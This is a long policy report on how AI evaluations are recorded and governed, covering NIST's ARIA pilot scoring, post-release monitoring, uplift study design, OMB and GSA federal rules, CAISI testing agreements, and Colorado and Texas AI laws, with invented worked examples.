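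For the same reason, the bank would learn little about how its chatbot handles fees from even a precise estimate of generalized accuracy on general-knowledge questions. It would do better to draw 100 questions at random from last year's customer messages. The population would then be well defined, and the bank could describe it in one line of the record.

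## Testing with people, in context and after release, 2024 to 2026

Suppose the bank tests its chatbot on 100 questions from last year's customer messages, and the chatbot quotes the right fee for 95 of them. Even a complete record of that test would not show how many customers learn the right fee, because no customer took part. Some might describe the wrong account, misread a correct answer or distrust it. If customers understand and use only 80% of the correct answers, the chatbot would help about 76% of customers.

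A benchmark also fixes its questions in advance, while in a conversation each question may depend on the last answer. NIST (2026) keeps the questions secret in a new program that tests models on blind data. Secrecy reduces contamination but doesn't add users to the test. According to NIST, evaluators can learn from field tests what content people encountered, how often the interaction did good or harm, and for whom. In GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, a NIST official argues that human testers can also reveal previously unknown effects.

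### The ARIA pilot

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) program tests complete applications. Under NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), model testing confirms an application's claimed capabilities, red-teaming puts it under stress, and field testing examines how people use it in ordinary life. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report that five organizations submitted seven applications to the pilot. Each application performed one or more of these tasks:

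| Task | What the user wants | Risk that the task stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Information about a series without plot spoilers | Release of private, proprietary or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | Meals that fit a diet or other preferences | Problems with personalization, such as harmful bias |
| Pathfinder | Factual help with planning a trip | Confident false statements |

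The tasks are harmless, so NIST could publish its instructions without helping anyone do damage. The tasks are what Appendix C of the misuse draft calls safe proxies, but they are fairly distant ones, since a chatbot that doesn't reveal how a series ends might still reveal an account number.

An application fails a guardrail if it releases prohibited content or withholds permitted content. Counting both prevents a chatbot from getting a perfect score by refusing every request.

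NIST (2025) published the materials for all three levels of testing. Model testing used 16 fixed prompts: three about television, eight about meals and five about travel. One was a request for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better." Red teamers tried to break the applications' guardrails. Field testers first chatted about any topic, then used the applications for the television, meal and travel tasks, sending as many messages as they wanted.

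Seven annotators then made 1,582 annotations on 508 dialogues. They made 964 annotations about risks and guardrails, but only 62 about how the conversation unfolded and whether it met the user's needs.

When asked whether an application had violated a guardrail, annotators initially answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. Excluding the "unable to determine" answers, 29% were "yes." In a smaller set of 267 answers that NIST labels "calibrated," 49 were "yes," or 18%. The two sets may cover different dialogues, so calibration does not necessarily explain the whole drop. Readers of a violation rate need to know which set it came from and how many "unable to determine" answers the evaluator left out.

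The testers also filled in questionnaires. Field testers rated qualities such as accuracy and completeness, and estimated how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. These estimates are closer to evidence of what people do than ratings of the chatbot's answer are, though they still record intentions rather than actions. Red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had succeeded, how much effort they had needed and what strategy they had used. The form takes each tester a few minutes and collects the number of attacks and the strategies, both of which are missing from CAISI's January 2025 list for red-teaming.

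### How a measurement tree turns answers into a score

NIST combined this evidence in its Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx). *Branching Out* (2025) describes CoRIx as an instrument that uses "measurement trees" to integrate different types of evidence. The answers to individual questions are at the bottom of the tree, and each level above summarizes the one below. The pilot's example trees have a score for validity at the top, meaning how far the application's output met the requirements of its intended use. Scores run up to 10, and a higher score means more risk.

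The published scores for Application C, a meal planner, fit these steps:

1. Convert the answers to each question into a score. In model testing, five annotation questions scored 9.00, 7.00, 5.33, 4.24 and 5.95.
2. Combine the questions. The annotators' average for model testing is 6.30. For the field testers' questionnaire, the published figure is the median, 2.03.
3. Average the annotators' and testers' scores at each level. Red-teaming comes to 3.39 and field testing to 2.80. Model testing stays at 6.30, because it had no human testers to question.
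4. Take the highest of the three. The final score is 6.30.

Taking the highest score is cautious, but it makes the final figure depend entirely on one level. For Application C, that level was the eight scripted prompts, and the people who used the application saw much less risk. The average of the three levels would have been about 4.2. Someone with a food allergy may well prefer the cautious rule, but a reader who doesn't know the rule could easily mistake 6.30 for the average user's experience.

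The final score also depends on whether item scores are combined using a median or an average. Five questionnaire items for Application B, which handled TV spoilers, scored 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0, giving a median of 5.00 and an average of 3.33. Using the average for that one branch would lower the application's final score from 4.29 to 3.55.

Outsiders can check this only because NIST published the lower levels of the tree, which are roughly equivalent to item-level results for a benchmark. Those levels also show a possible fault in one annotation question about content, which scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in the field tests of three applications, each on a different task. The question may have measured something that all chatbots share, or something about the annotators, but it barely distinguished the applications.

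NIST is still developing ways to carry measurement uncertainty up the tree. It also plans to explore weighting some indicators more heavily and to formalize the mathematics. In the pilot, staff decided after testing which questions counted toward validity, but NIST says future evaluations can decide this during design. Deciding in advance would be better, because an evaluator who has seen the answers can choose questions that give a convenient result, even unintentionally.

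NIST also warns readers not to compare the example scores of Applications A, B and C, since each did a different task. The *ARIA Program Companion Document* states that NIST does not define thresholds in its evaluation programs or recommend metrics to outside evaluators, so 6.30 is not a failing grade. The main finding was that all three levels of testing can supply both expert judgments and testers' perceptions for a single measure. This is not much help to someone choosing a meal planner, and the example scores don't identify the applications by name.

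### Monitoring after release

After a field test ends, the developer may update the model, and customers may start asking about something new. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) catalogs the difficulties of measuring a system after release. CAISI published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. As a research report, it does not recommend a procedure.

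CAISI held three workshops in April and May 2025, whose participants included experts from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 people from outside government. The researchers also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and finding the rest through citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments into six subjects: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. This method is good for finding problems but weak for estimating how common they are, because the participants were not a random sample of organizations that use AI.

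Several of the problems concern records, including the lack of a baseline. Participants asked whether organizations had established how well a system performed at the start, and wanted thresholds that would trigger a review. Suppose the bank checks 200 conversations at launch and finds the right fee in 97%, then checks another 200 six months later and finds it in 94%. The difference has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points, so a fall of three points could easily be chance. With 1,000 conversations each time, the standard error would be about 0.9 points, and the same fall would be hard to dismiss as chance. The bank therefore needs to keep the sample sizes as well as the percentages. One participant complained that people ignore uncertainty in monitoring altogether.

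The bank also has to find out which answers were right. Live conversations don't come with an answer key as a benchmark does, and correct labels may arrive late or never, so someone at the bank would have to look up the fee for each sampled conversation. The record should include how the bank chose the sample and who checked it, since staff who check only complaints will find a much higher error rate.

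Logs are another difficulty because the chatbot, the customer database and the company that runs the model may each hold part of the record. Rao and colleagues found that combining logs from scattered systems is hard. Logs can also contain personal data that a firm cannot legally share without consent. Even without names, the times and activities in a log may identify someone. The bank could therefore keep full conversations for a short period and only the grades, dates and model versions for longer.

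Customer feedback is cheaper to collect, but it can mislead. A workshop participant warned that people tend to ignore automatic surveys unless they are unhappy. If 100 of the bank's 1,000 customers are unhappy, and 30% of them reply compared with 2% of the others, the bank receives 30 unhappy replies and 18 happy ones. The replies would suggest that most customers dislike the chatbot, when only 10% do. If the bank records the response rate, here 4.8%, readers can at least see that the replies may not represent all customers.

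Incident reports have a similar bias because, according to participants, current monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Incident databases use different criteria, and some participants did not know where to report a model's bad behavior as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. The incident report fields suggested in the Generative AI Profile would help with the format but do little to encourage disclosure, since companies may gain nothing by disclosing their failures and could be sued.

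Rao and colleagues also highlight comparing evaluations from before and after release, so that each can improve the other. The bank could record, for example, 95% on the test questions in March and 88% in a checked sample of real conversations in June. If the gap persisted, the bank would know that its test questions were too easy or too unlike what customers ask.

### The TEVV-Athlon draft

ARIA came with its own tasks and questionnaires. On August 7, 2026, NIST released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2), which gives organizations a way to design their own assessments for anything from a statistical model to an AI agent.

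An organization using the framework builds a "TEVV-Athlon," a set of Events and Tools applied to a system to produce data on Blocks. The athletic name suggests that an Event is a test the system takes and a Tool is a means of collecting or scoring data. Blocks relate to the concepts the organization wants to measure. *NIST asks feedback on its TEVV-Athlon framework*, a notice from UMBC, a Maryland university, describes them as targeted measurement domains. ARIA would fit this vocabulary well, since its field test resembles an Event, its questionnaire a Tool and validity a Block.

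*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the four stages as articulate and organize, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesize and interrogate. NIST illustrates them in the draft with an example assessment. The version below, for the bank's chatbot, is invented, as are the records in the last column.

| Stage | What the bank does | Record it could keep |
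|---|---|---|
| Articulate and organize | Decides that customers should learn the right fee and that account details should stay private | Objectives, and who set them |
| Define and construct | Chooses three Blocks (correct fees, customers' understanding, privacy), three Events (300 scripted questions, a red-team exercise, a trial with 200 customers) and the Tools (a grading program and a questionnaire) | Test plan, with a reason for each measure |
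| Apply and measure | Runs the Events | Versions, dates, prompts, logs, grades and questionnaire answers |
| Synthesize and interrogate | Finds that 95% of scripted answers are right but only 76% of customers can state the correct fee afterward | Conclusions, their limits and what the bank did not test |

The last row shows the advantage of combining Events. With only the 95%, the bank would probably release the chatbot, and with only the 76%, it might replace a model that works well even though the real fault is confusing wording.

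Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, reports that NIST recommends several complementary methods, including real-world testing. He also highlights NIST's discussion of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the bank's developers get a bonus for scoring 98% on the 300 scripted questions, they may tune the chatbot to those questions while customers notice no improvement.

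Marks considers the framework's flexibility a strength. In his experience, organizations can become very good at proving they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. He would ask what the organization was trying to learn, why it chose its measures, which assumptions or limits affected the results, and what it did not test.

Marks is right that a standard set of tests would suit few organizations. The argument is much weaker for records, because two organizations can run different tests and still report the version, the date and the number of participants in the same way. His questions would make a decent start on a common form. Such a form would be especially useful for vendors' evaluation reports, which he notes organizations may receive instead of running every test themselves.

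### Uplift studies

A trial with 200 customers shows how well people do with the chatbot, but not whether they would have done just as well with the bank's printed list of fees. NIST lists missing baselines, including human baselines, among the open questions about AI measurement. An uplift study provides a baseline by comparing people who have the AI system with people who do not.

On November 24, 2026, NIST opened comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, the initial public draft of NIST SP 2400-801. The comment period runs until February 22, 2027. CAISI had already shown interest in productivity as well as misuse. In March 2026, NIST announced a collaboration with OpenMined, which makes software for working with private data. The collaboration would inform voluntary practices for measuring "workforce or productivity uplift."

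The record of an uplift study needs details that a benchmark record can leave out. The details discussed here come from the general logic of controlled experiments, not from NIST's draft. In the invented bicycle study, 30 of 40 beginners with a chatbot fixed their gears, compared with 18 of 40 with a printed manual, an uplift of 30 percentage points.

**Participants.** The record should describe the participants' experience and how the researchers recruited them, because a chatbot might add nothing for a trained mechanic. Precision also depends on the number of people. With 40 people in each group and rates of 75% and 45%, the standard error of the difference is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 40 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 40), or about 10.4 points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 10 to 50 points. Even if each person sent the chatbot 30 messages, that group would still provide 40 independent results, not 1,200.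 Halving the margin would take about 320 people in total, which costs far more than running a benchmark four times.

**Control group.** The 30 points measure the chatbot's advantage over a manual. If the control group had watched a good repair video and 26 of them had succeeded, the same chatbot's uplift would have been 10 points. The record also needs to describe how the researchers assigned people to groups. If participants chose their own groups, the more confident ones might all have picked the chatbot.

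Readers would need to know how the task defined a successful repair, the time limit, the tools on the bench and whether every bicycle had the same fault. If grading calls for judgment, the record should state whether the graders knew who had used the chatbot.

**Model access.** Having access to a chatbot is different from using it. Suppose 10 of the 40 people in the chatbot group never opened it, while 6 of the 40 with the manual secretly used a chatbot on their phones. Actual use then differed by 60 points (75% against 15%). If access made a difference only through use, a 30-point effect of access would imply an effect of use of about 30 / 0.60, or 50 points. An employer deciding whether to buy the chatbot for its staff might want the effect of access, while someone worried about determined misuse would be more interested in the effect of use. The developer may also update the model during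 a study that lasts several weeks, so recording one version number may not be enough.

**Analysis.** Suppose 10 people with the manual gave up. Counting them as failures gives the original 18 out of 40. Leaving them out gives 18 out of 30, or 60%, and cuts the uplift from 30 percentage points to 15. The researchers should decide how to treat such cases before they see the results, and record when they decided. They should also name their main outcome in advance. If they tested five independent outcomes and the chatbot affected none of them, they would still have about a 23% chance of getting at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level.

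The next table compares the record checklist with both methods. The middle column gives the stage of a TEVV-Athlon at which an evaluator would naturally settle each point.

| Checklist point | Stage of a TEVV-Athlon | What an uplift study adds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact system and version | Apply and measure | Any change of version during the study |
| Test items and their source | Define and construct | Time limit, equipment and materials |
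| Prompts and tools | Define and construct | Instructions and training for participants; the prompts they wrote |
| Sampling settings and number of trials | Define and construct | Number of people in each group and method of assignment |
| Grading method | Define and construct | Whether graders knew each person's group |
| Results with uncertainty | Synthesize and interrogate | Difference between groups; people who dropped out |
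| Known limits, including overlap with training data | Synthesize and interrogate | How participants differ from eventual users; AI use in the control group |
| Who tested and when | Apply and measure | Who recruited and paid the participants |

Recruitment, the control group and dropouts fit awkwardly into this table because the checklist was built around a benchmark score. A separate checklist for human studies would give each its own line.

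Mistakes in the record are also harder to fix when a test involves people. A firm that forgets to note its model's settings can often run the benchmark again, but the 80 beginners are no longer beginners once they have repaired a bicycle, so the researchers would have to recruit new people. The participants' consent also matters, because if they never agreed to let anyone else see their conversations, another laboratory may have no way to check how the researchers graded them.

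## Federal agencies and contractors: who must follow the guidance, 2023 to 2026

NIST's guidance is voluntary for federal agencies unless someone with authority over them, such as Congress, the President or the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), requires them to follow it. OMB is the White House office that sets management rules for the executive branch. Its main memos on AI in 2024 and 2025 required agencies to test some of their AI systems, but did not require them to follow NIST's guidance in that testing.

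### OMB's rules on using AI

OMB issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10) in March 2024, partly to carry out Executive Order 14110. Its testing rules covered "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI, roughly any system whose output was a principal basis for a decision that affected people's safety or rights. Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to apply minimum practices to these systems or stop using them.

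Under M-24-10, agencies had to "conduct adequate testing" to ensure that a system would work in its intended real-world context. They also had to write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, expected benefits, risks and data. Someone who had not been directly involved in developing the system then had to review the assessment and the test results, so agencies had to record the results in a form that someone outside the project could read.

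The AI RMF had a much weaker status, since agencies could comply without using it. OMB "encouraged" them to incorporate best practices "as appropriate" from the framework, international standards and a White House paper on AI and civil rights.

On April 3, 2025, President Trump's OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, and issued a companion memo on purchasing, M-25-22. M-25-21 merged M-24-10's two groups of systems into one, "high-impact AI", and gave agencies a year to document that they had put the minimum practices in place. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that agencies still have to test these systems, assess their impact and monitor them.

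| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) | M-25-22 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered by the testing rules | Safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI | High-impact AI | Most AI that agencies buy |
| Testing | "must conduct adequate testing" | "must develop pre-deployment testing" | "must, to the greatest extent practicable, test proposed solutions" |
| NIST's guidance | AI RMF "encouraged" | Not named | Not named |
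| Waivers | Yes, in writing | Yes, in writing | No procedure, but many duties apply only where "practicable" |
| What agencies publish | Summaries of waivers; plain-language descriptions of systems | Summaries of waivers; a list of AI uses | No test results |

Despite this continuity, the 2025 rules are looser about records. The impact assessment now has seven parts, which include a summary of the data used in testing but not the test results. OMB still requires an independent reviewer for the assessment but no longer specifies that the reviewer must see the results. It also dropped the requirements that agencies repeat their tests at least once a year and that they compare a rights-impacting system's performance across demographic groups.

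Two additions partly make up for this. The reviewer's comments must stay in the file, and the official who accepts the risk must sign the assessment, so investigators will know whom to ask about the evidence if the system later fails.

M-25-21 names no NIST document. This changed little legally, since agencies had only been "encouraged" to use the AI RMF, but officials who must "develop pre-deployment testing" are no longer referred to any advice on what to document. Overlap between test questions and training data appears only in a list of things agencies are "encouraged" to check in the AI they buy.

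The administration wanted agencies to adopt AI faster. In its announcement of the memos, the White House (2025) quoted Greg Barbaccia, a federal technology official, who blamed slow adoption on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". This complaint may justify fewer rules, but it is a poor reason to leave out test results, because an agency that has already run a test and written a seven-part assessment would need only a few minutes to add the score, the version and the date.

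Agencies can also legally avoid the minimum practices. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency with a long backlog of cases might well use the second reason. The officer must explain the decision in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and review it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Pilot programs of "limited scale and duration" are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. OMB does not define either limit, so a pilot could involve thousands of people.

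### OMB's rules on buying AI

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) applies to contracts that agencies put out for bids on or after September 30, 2025, and to older contracts that they extend after that date. It does not cover national security systems, AI that a contractor happens to use while doing other work, or common commercial products with some AI in them, such as a word processor that corrects grammar.

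Of the three memos, M-25-22 has the most demanding requirements for test records. Contracts must let agencies evaluate the system regularly, for instance every quarter. For their independent evaluations, agencies "must use data they have defined". This data should resemble what the system will handle in use and "should not be accessible to the vendor", which helps guard against contamination.

The agency may let the vendor run the tests instead, but it must then monitor them closely and require results "detailed enough for the testing to be independently verified or reproduced, if practicable". NIST's draft misuse guidance sets a similar standard, "in enough detail to reproduce it". Unlike NIST, OMB can order agencies to write its version into contracts, and a vendor that signs such a contract has to comply. The agency or the vendor can still avoid the requirement by arguing that it isn't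 practicable.

Contracts also "must detail" the vendor's testing procedures and must not stop the agency from sharing the procedures or results internally. OMB does not require contracts to allow agencies to share them publicly. In a footnote, OMB suggests that agencies can favor bidders that document their "testing scripts and protocols", but it does not require them to.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, had found that agencies and vendors struggled to tell when during a purchase to assess risks and impacts. The 2025 memos give a rough order. The agency first decides whether the planned use is likely to be high-impact, then tells bidders what documentation it will need. It tests the proposed systems before choosing one, and completes the impact assessment before anyone uses the system. If an agency waits until the impact assessment to ask for the vendor's test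 records, the contract may not entitle it to them.

### The General Services Administration's contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for much of the federal government, so its standard contract terms reach many vendors. In March 2026, GSA proposed a clause on AI in its draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Under the draft, a contracting officer "must insert" the clause in contracts for AI capabilities.

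Industry objected, and GSA released a narrower draft on June 17. According to the law firm PilieroMazza, it applied only to GSA contracts in which a large language model would process government data. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, mentions a trade-secret exception to the documentation duties. Such an exception could greatly affect test records, because a vendor may consider its prompts or grading method a trade secret.

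GSA issued the clause as a "deviation", a departure from the normal purchasing regulations that it can use before it finishes a formal rule (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on October 19, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) describes a contract clause that combines notice of a model change with access to the new model and the buyer's right to run its own tests. This goes further than M-25-22, under which agencies "should consider" requiring notice of new features. Suppose an agency tests a chatbot in December and the vendor replaces the underlying model in March. The agency would know from the notice that its December results were out of date, and with access to the new model it could repeat the test before the switch and compare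 the two scores.

### The executive order on frontier models

President Trump's June 2026 order on the most capable AI models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), is mandatory for officials, who "shall" carry out its instructions, and voluntary for developers, who "would be able to" take part. Several agencies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA), had 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". NIST has only a consulting role.

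Participating developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order is stricter about the government's own computers and calls for "Binding Operational Directives" on cyber defense.

The benchmark process is classified, and officials share its assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework, but it did not disclose the text, metrics or start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still not public in September, so outsiders could not check whether participating developers had agreed to keep any particular test records.

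Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. It includes independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Auditors need good records, so the audits could lead companies to keep better ones even without a legal duty. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed this voluntary step toward self-regulation but noted that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. A "morally binding" commitment also lacks the force of an enforceable contract, under which a customer could demand a missing test report.

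### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI's agreements to test models before release are voluntary too. They focus on national security risks from hacking, biology and chemical weapons, and the testing began under President Biden, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). In March 2026, NIST counted three agreements with leading developers. On May 5, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Knowledge Hub Media, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*).

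NIST says that under this type of agreement, CAISI keeps its access after the model's release. The developer also waives its terms of service so that CAISI can try to get around the model's safeguards, which ordinary users may not be allowed to do. The confidential results help the developer improve its safeguards and CAISI improve its methods. CAISI also leads a task force on national security testing, whose members include the NSA and the Department of Energy. The task force is partly meant to pass findings to other security officials.

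The public sees much less. NIST lists published evaluations of DeepSeek's models, and joint tests with the UK's AI institute from when CAISI was the AI Safety Institute. CAISI's reports on Chinese models sometimes include scores for American models, such as GPT-5.5, for comparison, but those scores are not a full account of what CAISI found before the American models were released.

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A detailed report on how a model helped with a biological weapon could be dangerous, and developers might refuse access if they expected CAISI to publish every weakness. But CAISI could withhold the results and still publish the model version, test dates, general method and number of trials. That would be consistent with CAISI's draft misuse guidance, which recommends that developers disclose as much about their evaluations as they safely can.

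### CAISI and the USAi platform

CAISI can influence agencies' own testing more directly through USAi, GSA's platform for trying out and buying generative AI. *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that more than 25 agencies were using the platform in June 2026 and that GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year. The platform includes evaluation tools, and GSA presents it as a way for staff to explore models before deciding what to buy.

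In March 2026, CAISI and GSA signed a memorandum of understanding on evaluating AI for the platform. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes plans for guidelines on assessing systems before use and tools for measuring their performance afterward. GSA says CAISI will help it choose and interpret benchmarks and test models in real federal work. The two will also write guidelines and checklists that other agencies can use.

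That verb leaves agencies free to ignore the checklists, and neither announcement includes a commitment to publish the test results. The agreement could still affect records more than a memo that "encourages" good practice, because people tend to fill in the forms they are given. If the USAi checklist had a field for the number of trials per question, more than 40 agencies could record it in the same way. Neither announcement mentions NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's draft on benchmark evaluations, but its list of protocol settings would be an obvious starting point for the checklists.

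### Example: a chatbot that helps decide benefit claims

Suppose an agency asks for bids in December 2026 and buys a chatbot through a GSA contract. The chatbot reads each benefit claim and recommends approval or denial, and an official makes the final decision.

OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it serves as a principal basis for deciding claims for critical federal benefits. This presumption still covers a chatbot used this way when an official is involved, because a system can be high-impact with or without human oversight. If officials used the chatbot only to look up rules, the agency could decide that it was not high-impact, but someone would have to explain why in writing to the chief AI officer.

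The agency and the vendor would need the following records:

| Record | Who holds it | Rule and wording |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment, with the reviewer's comments and a signature | Agency | M-25-21: "must be documented" |
| Evidence of testing before use, and a plan to reduce risks | Agency | M-25-21: "must develop" the testing and "must document implementation" |
| Vendor's testing procedures | Agency and vendor, in the contract | M-25-22: contracts "must detail" them |
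| Test claims for independent evaluations | Agency only | M-25-22: "must use" its own data |
| Detailed results of any tests the vendor runs in the agency's place | Vendor and agency | M-25-22: agency must "require" them, "if practicable" |
| Evidence of testing and human review after release | Agency | M-25-21: "must conduct" both, "where feasible" |
| Any waiver | Agency; OMB gets a report and the public gets a summary | M-25-21: "must" report and "must publicly release" |
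| Entry in the list of AI uses | Agency, OMB and the public | M-25-21: "must inventory" |

GSA's clause may also require tests of any replacement model. The June draft covered contracts in which a language model processes government data, as one does in this chatbot, but the agency would need to check the final wording in its own contract.

Suppose the vendor reports that the chatbot made the right recommendation on 92% of 500 sample claims. The agency then tests it on 400 past claims that the vendor has never seen, and the chatbot gets 340 right, or 85%. The 95% interval for the agency's result is about 81.5% to 88.5%, so chance in the agency's sample is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The vendor may have tuned the chatbot to its own samples, or the agency's claims may be harder. The agency would not have found the gap without its own test data.

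The agency could record this test in one sentence: "Before use, we tested the chatbot on 400 past claims and found its performance acceptable." Together with the impact assessment, that would arguably satisfy M-25-21, which has no field for the score, the chatbot's version, the prompts or the number of trials. If the vendor had run the same test instead, M-25-22 would call for enough detail to verify or reproduce it, which would normally include all four. An agency may so have to require more detailed records from its vendor than it keeps itself.

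The agency could fix this by following NIST AI 800-2 in its own tests, although neither memo directs it to. It could also use the contract to require the vendor to record the draft's protocol settings.

A claimant who is wrongly denied the benefit can do less with these records. Under M-25-21, the agency must offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". But OMB states that the memo "does not create rights or obligations for the public", so the claimant could not use it to make the agency test the chatbot or hand over the results. The claimant could find the chatbot in the agency's public list and read a summary of any waiver, but neither has to include the 85% figure.

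## State laws, lawsuits and private contracts, 2024 to 2026

Outside the federal government, NIST's voluntary guidance can gain legal force in four ways. A legislature can make following the guidance part of a legal defense, or require companies to consider it. A court can treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done. A buyer and a seller can write it into a contract.

The table compares five state laws as of December 5, 2026.

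| Law | Status | Link to NIST | Test records that must exist | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Starts January 1, 2027 | None | None named; system versions and change logs | Attorney general; consumers can get the version number |
| Texas HB 149 | In force since January 2026 | Generative AI Profile is part of one defense | None | Attorney general, after a complaint |
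| Montana's law on critical infrastructure | In force | Companies must consider the AI RMF or another framework | None | No one specified |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | "National standards", none named | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and results | Public; some summaries go only to the state |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |

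### Colorado's repealed defense

Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists the act's main duties, which included using reasonable care to avoid discrimination, assessing the impact of high-risk uses and running a risk-management program. The act also offered a defense to companies that found and fixed their own violations, if they otherwise followed the AI RMF or a comparable framework.

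That defense may never have helped anyone. In August 2025 Colorado moved the act's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, Government Technology reported. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act. According to LawFuel, xAI argued that the act was too vague, compelled speech and regulated businesses outside Colorado. A court could rule on all three arguments without deciding whether any company had followed NIST's guidance.

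Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* describes the 2024 act as scrapped before it could take effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) is less clear. It repeals the old act effective January 1, 2027, so on a literal reading that act has applied since June 30. Either way, the defense based on the AI RMF should disappear within a month, unless xAI's lawsuit delays the new law, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) raises as a possibility.

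The new law applies to automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, homes, loans, insurance, health care, education and public services. It does not mention NIST. Developers must keep records showing their compliance, including system versions and change logs, for at least three years. They must also tell the companies that use their tools about known limitations.

When such a tool contributes to a loan denial, the applicant can ask for its name and version number. The version is the first item on the record checklist, and Measure 2.1 of the AI RMF omits it. But SB 26-189 does not mention test results, so the applicant could learn that the lender used version 3.1 without learning how often that version is wrong.

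The word "known" also gives developers an incentive to test less thoroughly. In the earlier example, a lender's model was right for 84% of applicants overall but only 60% of those from one region. A developer that calculated only the overall figure could honestly report no known limitations, while calculating the regional results would give it one to disclose.

### The defense in Texas

Texas has a defense much like Colorado's old one, but it is narrow because most of the prohibitions in HB 149, codified as the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), concern intentional conduct. Nobody may, for example, develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or in a way that intentionally aims to encourage suicide or crime. A company does not break these rules by releasing a chatbot without testing it, even if the chatbot gets a quarter of its answers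 wrong.

If the attorney general finds a violation, the company has 60 days to fix it, document the fix and change its policies as needed. If the company does so, the attorney general cannot sue. The defense therefore matters mainly when a company missed that chance or could not undo the violation. The penalty for a violation that cannot be undone is $80,000 to $200,000.

A defendant is not liable if it discovered the violation in one of four ways:

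- through feedback from someone who believed a violation had occurred
- through testing, including red-teaming
- by following guidelines from state agencies
- through an internal review, if it "substantially complies" with the latest Generative AI Profile or another recognized risk management framework

Only the internal review depends on NIST's guidance. A company whose red team found the violation can use the defense without having followed that guidance. It would still need to prove that the red team found the violation, so a dated record of the test would be useful, although the law does not require one. Banks need the defense less, because a federally insured bank that obeys all banking laws automatically complies with the section on discrimination.

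After receiving a complaint through the office's website, the attorney general can demand information including "any metrics" the company uses to evaluate performance, any known limitations, and other documents reasonably necessary for the investigation. As under Measure 2.1, a metric could mean only the scoring rule, but "other documents" should cover the scores as well. The attorney general can therefore obtain existing test records, but this provision does not require anyone to create them. Members of the public cannot sue under HB 149.

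### What "substantially complies" can mean

HB 149 does not define substantial compliance. In law, the term usually means meeting a rule's essential requirements despite minor lapses. That meaning is hard to apply to the Generative AI Profile, which contains 212 suggested actions and no requirements.

On a strict reading, a company substantially complies if it takes nearly all the actions relevant to its system and role. On a lenient reading, it complies if it considers the actions, selects those that suit its risks and resources, and carries them out. The lenient reading is closer to what NIST wrote. But if a company could select almost nothing and still comply, the condition would be nearly meaningless, a result courts generally try to avoid when interpreting statutes.

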